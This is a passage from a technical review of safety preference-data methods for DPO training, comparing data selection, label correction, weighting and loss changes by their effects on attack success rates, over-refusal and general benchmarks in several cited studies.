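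Because the method squares the features, it can hardly detect wrong labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which leaves the squares unchanged. Pairs in the largest dataset have no residual features, so a reversed label there doesn't affect the selection. In the other datasets, a reversed label can affect only the residual features, and Zhang and colleagues note that the adjustment for unusual pairs pushes most of these towards zero.

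The method also cannot distinguish a difference in safety from one in style, since hidden embeddings reflect both. In this mixture, though, the strongest directions mostly concerned safety. Nearly all the example pairs that Zhang and colleagues give for these directions contrast a refusal or a warning with a harmful answer.

The table gives the mean ASR over four benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and over-refusal on XSTest's harmless questions, all in per cent.

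| Pairs used for DPO | Gemma 3 1B: ASR | Gemma 3 1B: over-refusal | Llama 3.2 3B: ASR | Llama 3.2 3B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 12.8 |
| 30,000 at random | 30.8 | 24.4 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| 30,000 by strength only | 23.1 | 20.6 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| 30,000 by the full method | 22.8 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| All 259,000 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 |

Training on the selected pairs gave a much lower ASR than training on random ones, without increasing over-refusal. Most of the benefit came from choosing strong pairs. Also favouring variety made little difference at 30,000 pairs, but at 10,000 it cut Llama's mean ASR from 9.2% to 4.4%. MMLU scores stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained models' scores. Llama was slightly safer and scored better on TruthfulQA when trained on the full dataset than on the selected pairs.

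On Gemma, selection appears to beat the full dataset, but I am cautious about this result because the full-data robustness score matches, to four decimal places, the score of another method trained on 10,000 pairs. This may be a copying error.

These results don't show that mixing datasets did harm. Training on the whole mixture lowered ASR on both models, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train on any of the five datasets alone. The method seems mainly to save computing time. Selecting 30,000 pairs and training on them took about a sixth as long as training on the whole mixture.

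### Clear contrasts or hard cases

A simpler filter keeps only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on PKU-SafeRLHF, using all 63,094 pairs in one set of runs and 5,406 pairs of this kind in the other. The table shows ASR under a jailbreak that forbids the usual wording of a refusal. ASR was 0.349 before DPO.

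| Number of pairs | From the full dataset | Safe/unsafe pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.288 |
| 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.240 |
| 2,000 | 0.263 | 0.128 |
| 5,000 (full) or 5,406 (filtered) | 0.250 | 0.003 |
| 63,094 | 0.099 | – |

The filtered pairs did better at every size, and training on 5,406 of them gave better results than training on a dataset almost twelve times as large. Training on the larger dataset also involved more updates, so the filter's advantage can't come from longer training. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, but repeated runs with 100 and 200 pairs differed by about 0.01 or less.

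Over-refusal makes the Qwen result much less attractive. After training on the filtered pairs, the model refused 69.2% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 47.6%. Guan and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the full dataset, so it is unclear whether filtering made it worse. Their results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are more convincing. ASR under the same jailbreak was 0.125 with the full dataset and zero with the filtered pairs, while over-refusal was similar, at 9.2% and 8.8% respectively.

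The safety gains from filtered pairs were also easy to undo with further training. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered-pair models on 20,000 harmless instructions, then tested them with a jailbreak in which the model plays an unscrupulous character. The average attack success rate across three models rose from 0.027 to 0.436.

The filter may have helped in two ways. It removed pairs from which a model can learn nothing about when to refuse, and it ensured that the chosen response was the safe one. The second effect could be large if some of the original labels favoured the more helpful response over the safer one. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

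The results for this filter may not extend to data from several distinct generators, because all the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF came from three small Alpaca models. In the earlier example of a pool with one cautious and one less cautious generator, the filter strengthened both the safety signal and the link between style and label.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, favoured nearly the opposite kind of pair. They computed the implicit reward margin of a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through preference training on every pair. They then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, whose responses were hardest for the Llama model to tell apart. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

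| Dataset | Smallest margins (10%) | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The selected pairs beat random pairs by about a point on each dataset. On Skywork, even a random tenth beat the full dataset, so some of the gain over full training came from using less data.

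Qi and colleagues justify the method by noting that DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. But they rank pairs by margins from the Llama model, and every pair has the same weight when the target model starts training. So the ranking can only predict which pairs will stay hard during training. It might discard pairs that a style cue makes easy, which would be useful for cross-source data, but nobody has tested this.

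The ranking has an obvious weakness for safety data because it puts negative margins first, and a margin is negative when the Llama model has learned to favour the rejected response. The method would select a pair with a margin of −3 caused by a reversed label before a pair of good refusals with a margin of 0.1. It would select last a pair with a margin of 4, in which a refusal clearly beats a scam message. Qi and colleagues measured safety only through reward models trained on the selected pairs. Their accuracy on safety comparisons was 1.4 to 4.3 points higher than that of reward models trained on the full datasets. The study did not measure ASR or over-refusal in any language model.

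### Correcting the labels

SafeDPO, the 2025 method that Cherednichenko and Klypa compared with DPO, relies on a separate safety label for each response. It swaps the chosen and rejected responses if only the chosen one is unsafe, drops the pair if both are unsafe and otherwise keeps the original preference.

Swapping the labels would repair the cross-source pair in which GPT-4o drafts the message to the grandmother and the target model declines, making the refusal the chosen response and GPT-4o's message the rejected one. It would also slightly weaken the link between source and label, since GPT-4o's response would sometimes be rejected. But GPT-4o's response would still be chosen in most pairs, and training on pairs of two refusals would still reward its style.

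SafeDPO also changes the loss. When the chosen response is safe and the rejected one isn't, it subtracts a constant Δ from the margin m, so the pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(Δ − m) instead of σ(−m). For example, if Δ is 5, a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.007 in ordinary DPO. The pair therefore continues to affect training for longer. But if the margin grew because the model learned differences in style, the extra training can reinforce those differences too.

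*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeDPO with DPO on Qwen2 7B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and Vicuna 7B. The study used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones. SafeDPO raised the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests by 1.7 to 2.5 points. But it did 2.6 to 18.6 points worse than DPO on all three models against GCG, a jailbreak that adds a computer-optimised string of characters.

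This comparison provides very little evidence about correcting labels. For the harmful prompts, Zhao and colleagues had already kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, so the swap had nothing to correct and they effectively tested the constant Δ. A better test would train DPO and SafeDPO on cross-source pairs with unchecked labels, and add a third version that makes the swaps but leaves the loss unchanged.

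*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) covers cleaning preference data before training in general, not just for safety. A simple method is to have a second judge label each pair and keep only the pairs where it agrees with the original label. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, the second judge is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 72% of the pairs and both are wrong on 2%. The filter therefore keeps 74% of the data and reduces the error rate from 20% to 2.7%. But if both judges make the same mistakes because both favour responses with headings, the filter removes none of the errors. A second judge from the same model family as the first is therefore a poor choice when one of the generators also belongs to that family.

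### Weighting pairs and responses

A developer can give unfamiliar pairs less weight instead of dropping them. WPO, from 2024, weights each pair by how probable its responses are under the current target model. This makes off-policy data behave more like on-policy data, because the pairs that the target model might have produced have the most influence.

Two example pairs for the grandmother request show how the weighting works. In pair A, the target model wrote both responses and gives each a typical probability of 0.8 per token. In pair B, GPT-4o wrote the refusal, which the target model gives 0.4 per token, and the target model wrote the scam message, which it gives 0.8. Multiplying the two typical probabilities gives a weight of 0.64 for A and 0.32 for B, so A counts twice as much. The calculation has to use probabilities per token. With whole-response probabilities and 100-token responses,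 B's weight would be 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller than A's, and B would have almost no effect on training.

Weighting of this kind can help when a dataset contains both sorts of pair. If every pair looks like B, the weights are all about equal, so the effect is similar to lowering the learning rate, and GPT-4o's style still predicts every label. In safety training, a model that rarely refuses may also assign a good refusal low probability, so that the pair gets little weight even though it is important for the model's training.

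Balanced DPO, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, adjusts the two responses within a pair separately. It estimates how much the prompt x reduces the model's uncertainty about a response y:

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

Each H is the model's average uncertainty (entropy) about the next token, without the prompt in the first case and with it in the second. Zhao and colleagues call I mutual information and treat it as a measure of how well the model understands a response. They multiply the chosen response's implicit reward by λ⁺ and the rejected one's by λ⁻, where

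λ⁺ = 2 I(x, y⁻)^α / ( I(x, y⁺)^α + I(x, y⁻)^α )

and λ⁻ has I(x, y⁺)^α on top instead. They set α to 1.5. A further factor keeps the pair's overall weight the same as in ordinary DPO.

If I is 2 for the refusal and 1 for the scam message, λ⁺ is about 0.52 and λ⁻ is about 1.48. Compared with ordinary DPO, training then pushes the refusal's probability up about half as hard and the scam message's probability down about one and a half times as hard. This case is typical, since Zhao and colleagues found that the safe response usually had the higher I for harmful prompts. The weighting could increase likelihood displacement because it relies more on lowering the probability of rejected responses.

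They based the method on an experiment that split the data at the median difference in I between the two responses and trained separate models on each half. Models trained on the half with larger differences had wider margins during training but were slightly less safe. The Mistral model trained on the other half scored 1.3 points higher on plain harmful requests and 4 points higher on XSTest's unsafe prompts. This fits the idea that easy pairs, which a model learns quickly, can teach it less about safety, but the effect is small.

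The table shows the percentage of safe answers for the full method.

| Target model | Plain requests: before | DPO | Balanced DPO | GCG jailbreak: before | DPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 65.3 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 |

Balanced DPO came first in every comparison here, and its scores on four general benchmarks stayed within two points of DPO's. The plain requests come from StrongREJECT, which has about 313 prompts. At that sample size, the gains over DPO exceed two standard errors on Qwen2 and Vicuna but not on Mistral. Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe part of XSTest, so they didn't measure over-refusal, and some of the improvement could come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

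They also didn't test data from distinct generators. Mutual information might detect some unfamiliar external responses, but it doesn't measure style. If GPT-4o's refusals and the target model's own responses have the same mutual information, both weights are 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

### Changing the loss

Suan, Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, replaces the DPO loss with two terms. The first is

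L_P = −log σ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) + τ )

where τ is a constant that they set to 1. The reference model doesn't appear in this term. A pair's weight is σ( log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x) − τ ), which is close to 0 if the target model already finds the chosen response much more probable and close to 1 if it finds the rejected one much more probable. Ordinary DPO would start both pairs at 0.5. Suan therefore spends little effort on refusals that the model already gives, which should limit over-refusal.

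The second term keeps both responses near their original probabilities:

L_R = log cosh( ½ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) ) + log cosh( ½ log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The full loss is L_P + βL_R, and ordinary DPO has no term comparable to L_R. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is smallest at zero, so L_R grows if either response's probability moves up or down. The gradient of βL_R with respect to each response's log-probability never exceeds β/2 in magnitude, however far the probability has moved. If the log-probability of the chosen refusal falls by 1 nat, this gradient pushes it back up with magnitude 0.23β.

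Cherednichenko and Klypa trained base models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF after supervised fine-tuning. They report that Suan came close to DPO and SafeDPO on attack success rate (ASR), with less over-refusal and better answers. On Gemma-2, it also avoided the likelihood displacement they saw with DPO and SafeDPO. They tuned Suan's settings on ASR, over-refusal and answer quality but used published defaults for the other methods, which gave Suan an advantage. A sweep over β on Llama 3.1 partly addresses this concern, since Suan still over-refused less and gave better answers at every value they tried.

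I doubt that this would carry over to cross-source pairs. The first term compares the total probabilities of the two responses, which depend on style and length as well as safety. If GPT-4o's refusal has a log-probability of −150 because its wording is unfamiliar, and the target model's own refusal has −80, the pair gets almost full weight even though both are safe. It keeps that weight until GPT-4o's wording is about as probable as the model's own. Ordinary DPO would reduce the pair's weight once the margin had grown. The weight could also be too low when a short refusal is paired with a long harmful answer. The harmful answer may be less probable simply because it has more tokens, so Suan could treat the pair as already learned when the model still tends to comply.

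### Matching the remedy to the cause

None of these methods directly removes a generator's style as a cue. The developers of LLM-jp-4 limited the difference in length, which removes at most one part of that cue, and Wang and colleagues' controls for length, format and relevance had no clear effect. Balancing the sources, so that each generator supplies as many chosen as rejected responses in its pairs with every other generator, would be more direct.

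Balancing the sources can discard most of the data. In the earlier pool with refusal rates of 90% and 40%, the less cautious generator is the only one to refuse in 400 of 10,000 pairs. A balanced dataset with a safety contrast in every pair would therefore keep only 800 pairs. To get more pairs, the developer could collect more responses from the less cautious generator, or sample each generator several times on each prompt and pair its refusals with its own harmful answers. The second option removes the link between source and label and discards much less data.

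Wrong safety labels are easier to fix if a reliable safety classifier is available. SafeDPO's swap and the safe/unsafe filter both correct them. DOG-DPO mostly ignores the direction of the label, and selection by small margins may favour reversed labels. Weighting by probability targets unfamiliar responses, so it does not help when a familiar response has the wrong label.

For pairs that are too similar, the safe/unsafe filter again looks like the best first choice. Razin and colleagues' results with their similarity filter suggest that a developer who switches to self-generated data may still need the safe/unsafe filter. Suan doesn't remove similar pairs, but its second term should limit the displacement they cause.

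A comparison with self-generated data would be easy to add to any of these studies. The developer would take the prompts from the repaired dataset, sample eight responses to each from the target model, and use a safety classifier to form pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. Training one copy of the model on these pairs and another on an equal number of repaired pairs, with the same number of updates, would show whether the repair is worth the effort. The comparison would also have to measure over-refusal, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure and which rose sharply on the smallest model in Guan and colleagues' study.
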